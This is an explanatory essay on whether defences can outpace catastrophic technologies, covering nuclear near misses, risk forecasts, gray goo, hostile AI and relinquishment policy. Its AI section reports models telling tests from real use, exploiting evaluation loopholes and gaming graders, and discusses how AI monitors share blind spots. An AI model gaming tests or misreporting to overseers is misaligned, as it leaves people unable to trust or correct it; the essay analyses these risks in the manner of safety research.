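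Other agreements limited the number of countries with the bomb. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 must deserve some credit for the much lower number, as do the alliances that made a national arsenal unnecessary for countries such as Germany and Japan. Inspection was feasible because making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large, conspicuous plants. American presidents also showed the kind of wisdom Kurzweil had in mind when they accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although neither opponent had any.

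Luck played a part as well. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had lost contact with Moscow and could not tell whether war had begun. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, said decades later that the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo and that Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, talked him out of it. Arkhipov could easily have been on one of the other three submarines. Other Soviet officers doubted that the captain came so close to firing.

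On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so we can't be sure that he prevented a nuclear war. Still, US-Soviet relations were at their worst in twenty years, and a different officer might have passed the warning on as real.

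Deterrence and treaties would probably work less well against a cheap weapon that copies itself. Deterrence requires knowing who attacked and being able to hurt them. Satellites can trace a missile back to its launch site, but a virus may spread for weeks before anyone notices it, and Esvelt's zealots would not care about retaliation. A treaty can ban biological weapons without stopping countries from making them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against such weapons, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

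The most serious loss is the scarcity of materials that helped limit nuclear weapons. Screening DNA orders is an attempt to create scarcity artificially, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced AI chips the way governments once treated uranium. The comparison is reasonable for training, because the most capable AI models require enormous numbers of these chips. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, which is impossible with uranium.

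Avoiding nuclear war depended on the wisdom of only a few leaders and officers, whom their governments had selected and trained. If a plague were cheap to make, avoiding one would depend on the wisdom of everyone able to make it. Arkhipov and Petrov also acted while a nuclear attack could still be prevented, whereas a virus spreads without further orders once someone has released it.

### What 81 quiet years can prove

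Even for nuclear weapons, the record is much less informative than it seems. Under the statistical "rule of three", if an event has not happened in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its chance per trial, or hazard, is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *h*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small hazard *h*. For the 81 years since 1945, the limit is 3/81, or about 3.7 percent a year. The table shows how likely the clean record was at various hazards, and what each hazard would mean for the 74 years from 2027 to 2100.

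| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of none before 2101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 93% |
| 1% | 44% | 48% |
| 2% | 19% | 22% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 6% |

The record makes an annual hazard of 3.7 percent hard to believe, but it does little to distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent, because a clean record is only about twice as likely at the lower rate. Nuclear weapons would very probably stay unused this century at 0.1 percent, but would have only about an even chance of doing so at 1 percent.

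To get a single forecast, one has to say how plausible each hazard was before seeing the record. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After 81 quiet years, his rule gives the next year an 82/83 chance of being quiet. If it is, the following year has an 83/84 chance, and so on. When we multiply the 74 fractions together, nearly everything cancels:

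82/83 × 83/84 × … × 155/156 = 82/156, or about 53 percent.

Laplace's rule therefore gives a 47 percent chance that somebody will use a nuclear weapon in war before 2101. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, which we cannot determine from the record. Another standard assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to hazards near 0 and near 100 percent, and it lowers the chance to about 28 percent.

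Both calculations also treat every year as equally dangerous, though 1962 was plainly more dangerous than 1995. They count any use of a nuclear weapon in war, so one small bomb on a battlefield would count as much as the destruction of every large city. Nobody knows whether the coming decades will resemble those in the record. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

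Near misses add some information. Suppose there were ten incidents as serious as the two in 1962 and 1983, each with a one-in-twenty chance of leading to nuclear use. The world then had a 60 percent chance of getting through all ten, so our survival would not have required much luck, but a similar run of incidents in future would carry a 40 percent chance of nuclear use. The one-in-twenty figure is a guess, and someone who thinks the same incidents show that the safeguards worked will put it much lower.

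We can't even do this calculation properly for engineered pandemics. The years before anyone could engineer a virus don't count, and the number of people with the skills has changed too quickly for past years to be a reliable guide to future ones.

### Do survivors underestimate the danger?

A clean record can also mislead because people can study the past only if they are alive. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this leads survivors to underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have killed them. If 1,000 planets each have a 50 percent chance of a huge disaster, and intelligent life survives it or arises afterward one time in ten, then about 500 planets will be hit and about 50 of those will have observers. If the other 500 all have observers, only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or about 9 percent, will have the disaster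 in their past, although the true chance was 50 percent. The deadlier the disaster, the greater the error, and if nobody ever survives it, no observer will find it in the record. The paper was mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagreed in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that the historical record is not biased in this way and that our survival is evidence for low risk. Suppose we thought our planet was equally likely to have had a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of destruction. Out of 100 planets of each kind, 99 of the safer ones and 50 of the more dangerous ones would survive, so a survivor should be about two-thirds confident of living on a safer one. This calculation already includes the destroyed planets, so no correction is necessary.

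People disagree about whether our own existence can count as evidence. One argument is that we could never have found ourselves dead, so finding ourselves alive is not evidence either way, and the odds should stay at 50:50. John Leslie, the philosopher whose estimate of extinction Joy quoted, gave an example that supports the opposite view. A prisoner faces fifty expert marksmen, who all fire and all miss. He could not wonder about it if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. The example is convincing for anyone who was alive in 1962, but less clearly so for people born later, who did not exist before the danger and might never have been born.

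The answer matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors to record it. If the chance of a war since 1945 was 50 percent and a war would halve the number of people alive now, then a third of people across all possible histories would look back on one. The shadow would make a true 50 percent chance look like 33 percent, an error nearly as large as the gap between the Laplace and Jeffreys forecasts. The error would be much larger for events that leave few or no survivors. But most of the nuclear near misses remain visible despite the shadow, which is another reason to study them.

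### What forecasters think

Some people have tried to estimate the odds directly. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100 without a severe setback. This was his overall judgement, not a calculation. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord went through the dangers one by one and put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next hundred years. He put the risk from AI, the largest, at one in ten, engineered pandemics at one in 30 and nuclear war at one in 1,000. Ord assumed that people would respond to the dangers as they became clearer, so his figures already allow for some of the defence that Kurzweil predicted. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. In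 2024 he judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen since the book and that the risk from climate change had fallen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was more systematic. Held in 2022, it included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made their forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. After months of argument, the two groups' forecasts were barely closer. In 2024 the institute published a separate study of nuclear war, again with experts and superforecasters.

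These people were forecasting different events over different periods. The last column converts each estimate into the constant yearly chance that would produce it.

| Who | What happens | By | Chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees | Severe setback to civilisation | 2100 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 17% | 0.18% |
| Tournament experts | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |
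| Tournament superforecasters | The same | 2100 | 9% | 0.12% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 | 6% | 0.08% |
| Tournament superforecasters | The same | 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear experts | Nuclear war kills over 10 million | 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters on nuclear war | The same | 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

All the yearly figures are well below the 3.7 percent that the nuclear record rules out. Even at Rees's rate, the highest in the table, the chance of going 81 years without disaster would be better than even. So we cannot determine from history, or by waiting a decade, which of these forecasters is right.

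In 2025 the institute checked the same people's short-range forecasts against what had happened. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and accuracy was not clearly related to how much long-term danger a person expected. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent. An AI did so in July 2025. This suggests that the superforecasters' low estimates of long-term danger may depend partly on expecting slower progress. The evidence is inconclusive because faster AI progress might also help defenders.

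### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 Rees also made a testable prediction on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined and that fears of doom are overblown, bet against him in 2017, with $400 at stake.

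Covid-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, so the bet depends on where the virus came from. Rees was right if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker was right if it passed to people from an animal. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. That June the World Health Organization's advisory group said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary information.

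The origin of Covid-19 matters for more than the $400 at stake. A laboratory origin would mean that research had already caused one of the worst epidemics in a century, and any forecast based on past events would have to rise sharply. A smaller precedent is the influenza strain that reappeared in 1977, almost unchanged after some twenty years' absence, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Neither answer about Covid-19 would affect Kurzweil's admission about misuse, because nobody credibly claims that the pandemic was an attack. Six years after this largest test case, experts still cannot agree on whether it counts, which makes forecasts of biological disaster hard to score.

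### How much weight the numbers can bear

The answer can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The tournament's organisers also asked members of the public for the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage, and the typical answer was about 5 percent. When they instead asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, the typical answer fell to well under one in a million. Experts' answers presumably depend less on the phrasing, but experts too are estimating a risk that nobody has practice in judging.

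Rough numbers are enough for some decisions. A 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people by 2045 amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year, and a 5 percent chance to 25,000. Either figure would justify a great deal of spending on prevention. It is harder to judge whether defences are keeping pace, because that depends on how the risk is changing. The experts' estimates differ from the superforecasters' by a factor of two to six, and protection could improve or decay considerably within a gap that wide. A panel that answered the same questions every year would at least show which way its own opinion was moving, although its members might only be reacting to the news.

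## What could defend against self-replicating machines or hostile AI?

Kurzweil expected the later GNR technologies to protect people from the earlier ones. In his July 2005 lecture, Kurzweil (2006) said that nanobots, robots the size of a microbe or smaller, could protect the body from engineered viruses, and that intelligent technology could protect the world from hostile nanobots. He also asked what would protect people from a hostile intelligence greater than their own, but had no technical answer. Neither self-replicating nanobots nor a hostile AI more intelligent than people has existed, so there is even less of a record to study than with nuclear weapons. The arguments rest on physics, comparisons with living things and, for AI, tests of current models.

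### How fast could gray goo spread?

In April 2000, the month of Joy's essay, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex tried to calculate how quickly gray goo could turn the living world into copies of itself. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that the simplest such machine would contain about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If nothing slows the machines down, their total mass *M* after a time *t* is

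*M* = *M*₀ × e^(*t*/τ),

where *M*₀ is the mass of the first machine, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and τ is the copying time. The carbon in all living things could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Reaching that mass takes 76 times τ, or just over two hours.

The machines would also have to travel. A wind of ten metres a second would take about a month to spread them over the Earth from a single release site. An attacker could shorten this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites, or to 40 minutes with a million. A shortage of sulphur, which early designs need, might make copying up to 41 times slower, though a better design could use less of it.

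Heat is a stricter limit. Building a kilogram of machinery with foreseeable methods would release about 100 megajoules of heat, so machines that worked too fast would burn or boil the biomass they were consuming. Freitas calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which machines that have already consumed half the biosphere consume the rest.

| Average temperature at the Earth's surface | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
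|---|---|---|
| 12°C, about 4°C of warming | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C, when water boils | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that machines slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere, which he thought left plenty of time to respond. Faster machines would produce more heat and be detected sooner. His estimate depends heavily on how much energy it takes to build each kilogram of machine. Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory, and at that efficiency the process would take 14 hours instead of 20 months. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and living things are nowhere near it after billions of years of evolution.

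He found that there would be much less warning of a variant he called gray dust, airborne machines that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from gases in the air. They would block 1 percent of the sunlight after about 44 hours and all of it three and a half hours later. Growth would then slow, because machines in the shade get no power. If more discriminating dust monitors could detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their full density, the warning time would increase to about 14 hours.

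His remedy was to launch robots from a million sites, with 88 kilograms of them at each, to spread a net over the whole planet. The net would sweep the atmosphere clean in about a day. Somebody would have to build the robots in advance and keep them ready at every site. The inadequate American stockpile of masks in 2020 is a discouraging precedent, since masks are much easier to make.

Kurzweil worried more about a stealthy attack than about a visible front of destruction, which he thought would move slowly enough to fight. In a stealthy attack, the nanobots would first spread everywhere unnoticed, using only one in a thousand trillion of the biosphere's carbon atoms. By Freitas's figures, that is about one kilogram of carbon for the whole Earth. At a signal, they would multiply where they were and destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. Growing a thousand-trillionfold takes 50 doublings,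 so each would last 108 seconds, close to Freitas's minimum. By the heat calculation, nanobots multiplying that fast would burn the biosphere before they could convert it, but this would still achieve the goal of an attacker who wanted to destroy life.

Freitas had considered attacks of this kind, in which machines multiply quietly and then switch to destruction. To catch them while they were still multiplying, he imagined 10²¹ monitoring robots that would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Together the robots would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 0.1 percent as much power as humanity did in 2000. At that rate, they would find Kurzweil's hidden kilogram within a second if they could recognise it.

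### Shields, and machines that cannot copy themselves

The idea of such a patrol comes from *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), which calls it an active shield. An active shield would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs, rather than only block their way like a wall. The police nanobots in Kurzweil's testimony, which he called "blue goo", are the same idea. Drexler argued that shields were possible because living bodies have held off viruses and bacteria for a billion years. Defenders also fight on home ground, with prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge. He wanted engineers and hobbyists to compete at designing threats and shields in sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would incinerate their contents if anyone broke in.

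He acknowledged that dangerous replicators would become possible before a shield against them. They would be "far simpler to design than systems that can thwart them", as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, and engineers would need the same molecular tools to build the shield. Even vigorous preparation could not prevent what he called a time of danger. To get through it, he proposed that one trustworthy "leading force" get the tools first, keep rivals from catching up, and design the shield with automated engineering systems that work a million times faster than people. This plan rests on large assumptions and makes the defence against nanotechnology depend on very capable AI.

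Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, worked on prevention instead. Freitas credits the broadcast architecture to Merkle's *Self Replicating Systems and Low Cost Manufacturing* (1995). In this design, the building machines carry no plans, and a central computer sends them each step. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes them as "gutless wonders", barely able to follow an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left. A machine that loses contact with the computer cannot copy itself, so Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe".

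They point out that living cells work in much the same way, with the nucleus sending messages to simple protein-building machines called ribosomes. The comparison also shows a weakness, since a virus has no ribosomes and reproduces by feeding its own messages to the cell's. Kurzweil agreed that broadcasting would make nanotechnology safer than biology, but said that determined people could find ways to defeat it. Such people could also build a machine that carries its own plans. The broadcast architecture therefore mainly protects against accidents.

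By then, accidents had come to seem the smaller problem. To become gray goo, a tiny machine would have to move about, protect itself, carry its own plans, digest whatever it met and build copies of itself. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology as saying that nobody will combine those five abilities by mistake. By 2004 Drexler himself had concluded that nanotechnology does not need free-living replicators, and that weapons deserve more concern because they are easier to build and more likely to attract money. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list writer had similarly expected better fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons to arrive well before any battle between nanobots. The writer also thought the battles Freitas described were not devious enough to resemble a real arms race.

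### Must the defenders copy themselves too?

Freitas thought not. He wanted factories to make defensive robots in advance, so that nobody had to release a second self-copying machine to fight the first. If a defender takes a time *t*_d to find and destroy an attacker, and an attacker takes a time τ to copy itself, defenders can hold the attackers' numbers steady when

mass of defenders ≥ (*t*_d / τ) × mass of attackers.

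If copying takes 100 seconds and destroying takes ten, one kilogram of defenders can contain ten kilograms of attackers. In Kurzweil's argument from resources, this would make *k* one tenth, so defence would need a tenth of the resources of attack. Freitas had reason to expect a favourable ratio, because wrecking a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one, and attackers have to copy themselves and hide at the same time. But *t*_d includes the search, and nobody knows how long it would take to find a machine designed to stay hidden.

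A fixed stock also can't grow, so once the attackers outnumber what it can hold off, they keep pulling ahead. Doubling its size gains the defenders only the time the attackers take to double once, which is less than two minutes. Kurzweil, who debated the question with Freitas while writing his 2005 book, accepted that factory-made defenders would work in the early stages. He thought hostile nanobots would eventually become too intelligent for a static system, and that the defenders would then have to replicate, as immune cells do. The inequality supports Kurzweil if the attackers get a head start and Freitas if the monitors find them while they are few.

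Joy's objection in Wired applies to replicating defenders, which could attack what they are meant to protect, as in an autoimmune disease. After reading Freitas's proposals, Joy called a nanoshield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Kurzweil answered that people do suffer from autoimmune diseases, but that nobody would last long without an immune system.

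His reply is right about individuals but applies poorly to the planet. Evolution tested immune systems on countless animals and discarded the ones that failed, but there is only one biosphere to test a shield on. A shield is worth having if it removes more risk than it adds, and nobody can estimate either amount. Kurzweil himself noted that installing a self-copying immune system would look exactly like the first stage of a stealthy attack. Other countries would have to trust the builders about what it was. Even Freitas's monitors, which do not replicate, would give anyone who seized control of them access to every cell on Earth.

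In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it has not happened. Although chemists can fold DNA into small structures and physicists can move single atoms, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reports that there is little agreement on whether general atom-by-atom manufacturing is feasible and that academic researchers pay it little explicit attention. No shield has ever been tested, so the absence of gray goo is not evidence that shields work. Freitas's calculations show that a defence is physically possible, but not that anyone would build it in time, and they do not address how an intelligent attacker would respond to it.

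### Kurzweil's exception for AI

Kurzweil's general rule for defence was that "the solution has to be more intelligent than the challenge". People can meet this requirement for nanotechnology by designing a cleverer defence, but not for an AI more intelligent than they are. If such an AI is bent on your destruction, he said, "there is really not much you can do about it". This is a large exception to his forecast, because the other protections in it run on AI. If the AI that guards against viruses and nanobots turned hostile, people would lose those protections and face a worse threat at the same time.

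His remedy was to make sure that AI has good values. He expected AI to grow out of human civilisation, rather than invade like alien machines, and eventually to merge with human bodies and brains. He therefore thought that a society that practised openness and democracy would pass those values on to AI. He admitted that this was not foolproof but called it the best that people could do.

Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, found Kurzweil's answer to hostile AI inadequate. Kurzweil wrote that AI will reflect our values "because it will be us", and that an open free market is the best way to achieve this. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, asked which of us he meant. Nuclear weapons are also built and controlled by "us", yet hardly anyone would leave them to an open market. That same month, Kurzweil and Bill Joy had argued in the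 New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, so Kurzweil accepted secrecy for a danger that Hibbard considered smaller than AI.

By 2024 Kurzweil had added to the remedy but kept its core. He still relied on the market, since companies build AI to solve people's problems and each advance has to win customers. He wanted the powers of AI spread widely, so that its effects reflect humanity as a whole. He also endorsed research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One example he gave was "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to get an AI to report all the relevant information it has instead of the answers likely to please people. He thought explanations alone would not be enough, because even the best human Go player could not fully follow the reasoning of a program that plays far better.

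The market argument is the weakest of these because customers can reject only products whose faults they can see, and an AI's faults may stay hidden until it is powerful. Kurzweil also conceded that military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and may neglect safety. Spreading AI widely guards against one owner imposing its values on everyone, but it doesn't make any particular system safe, and it puts strong systems within reach of more people who would misuse them. The remaining defense is alignment research, although Kurzweil's book had stated that "no purely technical strategy" would work against hostile AI, because a greater intelligence will always get around a lesser one's measures.

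### Can trusted AI guard against untrusted AI?

Hibbard disagreed with that last claim. He argued that a greater intelligence will not get around protective measures if its designers have made it not want to. He expected other people to build AI with worse values, and proposed that well-designed systems help detect and eliminate such AI, much as Kurzweil proposed for viruses and nanobots. Drexler had suggested in 1986 that intelligent machines could "check and balance one another", as courts and legislatures do.

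The proposal has several strengths. A supervisor does not always have to be smarter than what it supervises, just as an ordinary auditor can catch a brilliant embezzler. People control the computers AI runs on, can read much of what it writes, and can run the same test thousands of times. They also do not have to supervise a vastly superior AI directly, because today's best trusted model could check a slightly stronger one, which could then check the next.

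Using AI to monitor other AI fails if the monitors share the faults of the systems they watch. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one harmful action in a thousand. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, about one in 20 gets past all three, and adding more monitors with the same blind spot would barely help. Shared blind spots are likely when companies train their models on similar data by similar methods. A hostile system would also look for them.

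A chain of models, each slightly stronger than the last, can also fail. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing sound values to the next, the chance that those values survive ten generations is about 60 percent. And if a hostile model is already far ahead of every trusted one, the chain never starts, which is the case Kurzweil had in mind.

### What tests of present models can show

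If AI is to absorb human values from the civilisation that produces it, it has to act on those values as well as know them. A model might explain, when asked, why it would be wrong to attack a stranger's computer, but still attack one to finish a task. Trouble may more realistically begin with such a model than with the hostile AI Kurzweil feared, which would be bent on destroying people.

Testers would have to catch such a model before anyone relied on it, and that is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use, and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, more often than before. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could also pass every test and still guard poorly in real use.

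AI might also help with alignment research. If AI agents could find ways to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in other models, defenders could put far more labour into alignment than the few people with the skills can supply, and that labour would grow as AI advanced. Kurzweil's forecast would then hold in the field he had excluded from it.

AI agents would probably help safety researchers first with faults that can be measured, because the agents could try an idea, see the score and try again. There is no such score for a model that hides its intentions, so somebody has to judge whether a proposed remedy makes sense. AI could therefore improve faster at carrying out safety research than at recognising good safety research, and an AI trusted as a guard would need to do both.

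Companies do not yet monitor their own systems as closely as the proposal requires. In October 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the method of training AI on human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control from people. One of his concerns is that training rewards a model for a high score, which is not quite the same as helping people, so the model may learn to game the grading. If he is right, guards trained the same way will have the same fault, and may report that all is well just to satisfy their graders.

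## Can defence be given a head start?

Kurzweil did not want people to wait and see whether defences keep up. Most proposals for improving the odds try to change the order in which dangers and protections arrive. Suppose that on present trends a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and good protection against it in fifteen, leaving five years without good protection. The table uses invented figures to illustrate what a policy has to achieve.

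| Policy | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Years without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 |
| All research goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7½ | 2½ |
| All research goes half as fast | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 |
| Danger comes three years later | Year 13 | Year 15 | 2 |
| Protection comes three years sooner | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 |
| Danger three years later, protection three years sooner | Year 13 | Year 12 | None |
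| A ban delays both by three years | Year 13 | Year 18 | 5 |

Delaying the danger by three years closes as much of the gap as getting protection three years sooner. But if the delay holds up protection too, it only postpones the dangerous period. Much of Kurzweil's case against relinquishment depends on the claim that it would delay protection too.

### Giving up research

Joy wanted to put off the danger forever by giving up whole fields. Kurzweil replied in his 2004 statement that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it results from a trend towards smaller devices in all of technology and many separate projects are pursuing it. He thought only a totalitarian system could stop such work, and that anything less would drive it underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He also called broad relinquishment "the surest way to prevent the development of the defensive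 technologies".

The Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew in secret after the 1972 convention, gives some support to Kurzweil's point that a ban would drive research underground. But that programme had a superpower's resources. A terrorist group cut off from journals, suppliers and trained graduates would probably advance much more slowly than an open field does, so a broad ban might well delay the danger. Kurzweil's argument about defence is stronger. The same laboratories study viruses and develop vaccines, so closing them would stop both.

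A narrow ban avoids this problem if the forbidden work contributes little to protection. Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* quotes Kurzweil's favourite example, the institute's own guideline, under which nanotechnologists agree not to develop physical entities that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Nobody has yet been able to build one, so nanotechnologists haven't had to give anything up to follow the guideline.

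Biologists now face a more serious version of the same choice. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the reverse. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating one. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little resistance to it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It could not digest much of the food that natural bacteria eat, but it might live on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Drugs might save some patients, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

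Some of the 38 had wanted to make such cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. The group asked other researchers not to create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts to do so.

The warning has had an effect. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has taken up the subject, and that scientists met to discuss it in Paris and Manchester in 2025. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some researchers want a ban or heavy restrictions. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but adds that preventing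 it is proving harder than one might think.

It is hard to decide where research towards mirror cells should stop. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. Chemists now build them one link at a time. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, could produce them much faster, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Researchers who give up only the finished organism may end up close to making one, but giving up the ribosome too may deprive patients of useful drugs.

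The conditions for relinquishing mirror life are unusually good. Few laboratories could attempt the work, nobody has an obvious way to profit from a whole mirror organism, and an attacker could not protect their own side from it. There is also time to act. Glickstein (2026) says in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, that scientists might be able to develop it in 10 to 30 years. Relinquishment would also do little to hinder defensive research, because researchers can test drugs against mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces.

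For the same reasons, success with mirror life would be little evidence that people could give up AI or influenza research, which many already depend on. Ten years without a mirror organism would also not show that the agreement works if nobody could have built one in that time. The real test of the agreement will come when a laboratory is a year or two from finishing one. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, although most of his colleagues thought it far too early to try. A court sent him to prison for three years. His experiment put a few children at risk, but a single defector who released a mirror bacterium might cause a catastrophe.

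### Openness or secrecy

Giving up publication is a milder step than giving up research, and Kurzweil argued both for and against it. In 2004 he argued that attempts to restrict knowledge about software viruses would have made responses far slower and probably shifted the balance towards the attackers. In October 2005 American scientists published the last parts of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed perhaps 50 million people, and described how they had rebuilt the virus. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) reported that he called the publication "extremely dangerous" and wanted the government to remove the data from GenBank, a public database.

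Eight days later he and Joy made the case together in the New York Times, under the title "Recipe for Destruction". They described the genome as the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought the weapon would be easier to build than an atomic bomb and could kill more people if released. They wanted scientists to share such data only with colleagues who could keep it secure.

The two positions are compatible if the advantage goes to whoever can use the knowledge sooner. A programmer who learns how a computer virus works may have a fix the same day. But in 2005, someone with the right skills could have turned a genome into a virus much faster than a company could have produced a new vaccine for everyone. Defenders also need a great deal of general knowledge, such as how influenza infects a cell, while attackers mainly need the exact sequence of one deadly strain.

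But Kurzweil would have to give up an argument to accept this reconciliation. He used the software record to argue for openness in biology, and that record doesn't support it if the case for openness depends on how quickly each side can act. He would also have to accept that somebody will decide which scientists may see what.

His fear about this particular genome now looks partly right. A US biosecurity advisory board had reviewed the work and supported publishing it because of its value for drugs and vaccines. Researchers did learn from it, finding for instance that a vaccine against the 2009 swine flu protected mice from the 1918 virus. Many people now have some immunity from related strains, so a release would probably do much less harm than the original pandemic. But the fragments that most DNA suppliers shipped in Esvelt's 2023 test came from this virus. Nobody is known to have misused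 the genome in 21 years, though that alone is weak evidence. Removing it from GenBank after publication would have achieved little, since anyone could already have copied it.

Both fields have moved towards delayed or selective sharing. Security researchers usually keep a software flaw secret until the maker has had time to fix it. The Microsoft-led team that found the gap in DNA screening gave its riskier data to a non-profit, which vets the scientists who ask for it. This is close to what Kurzweil and Joy requested. Vetting slows research down, and it can exclude an outsider who might have found the remedy.

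### Building the protection first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. It aims for the row of the table where the danger comes later and the protection sooner. It does not require stopping any field.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They described several ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. Gene therapy, which often uses viruses to carry genes into cells, can illustrate them. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, as when scientists remove the virus's ability to copy itself. A defensive technology, such as a mask, protects people without changing the virus. A substitute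 provides the same benefit more safely, for example by delivering the genes in droplets of fat.

Buterin calls his version d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. In a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he argued that people should speed up the technologies that make attack harder, such as clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information. His reasons were partly political. He thought that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, can more easily stay free because their people do not need a powerful ruler to protect them.

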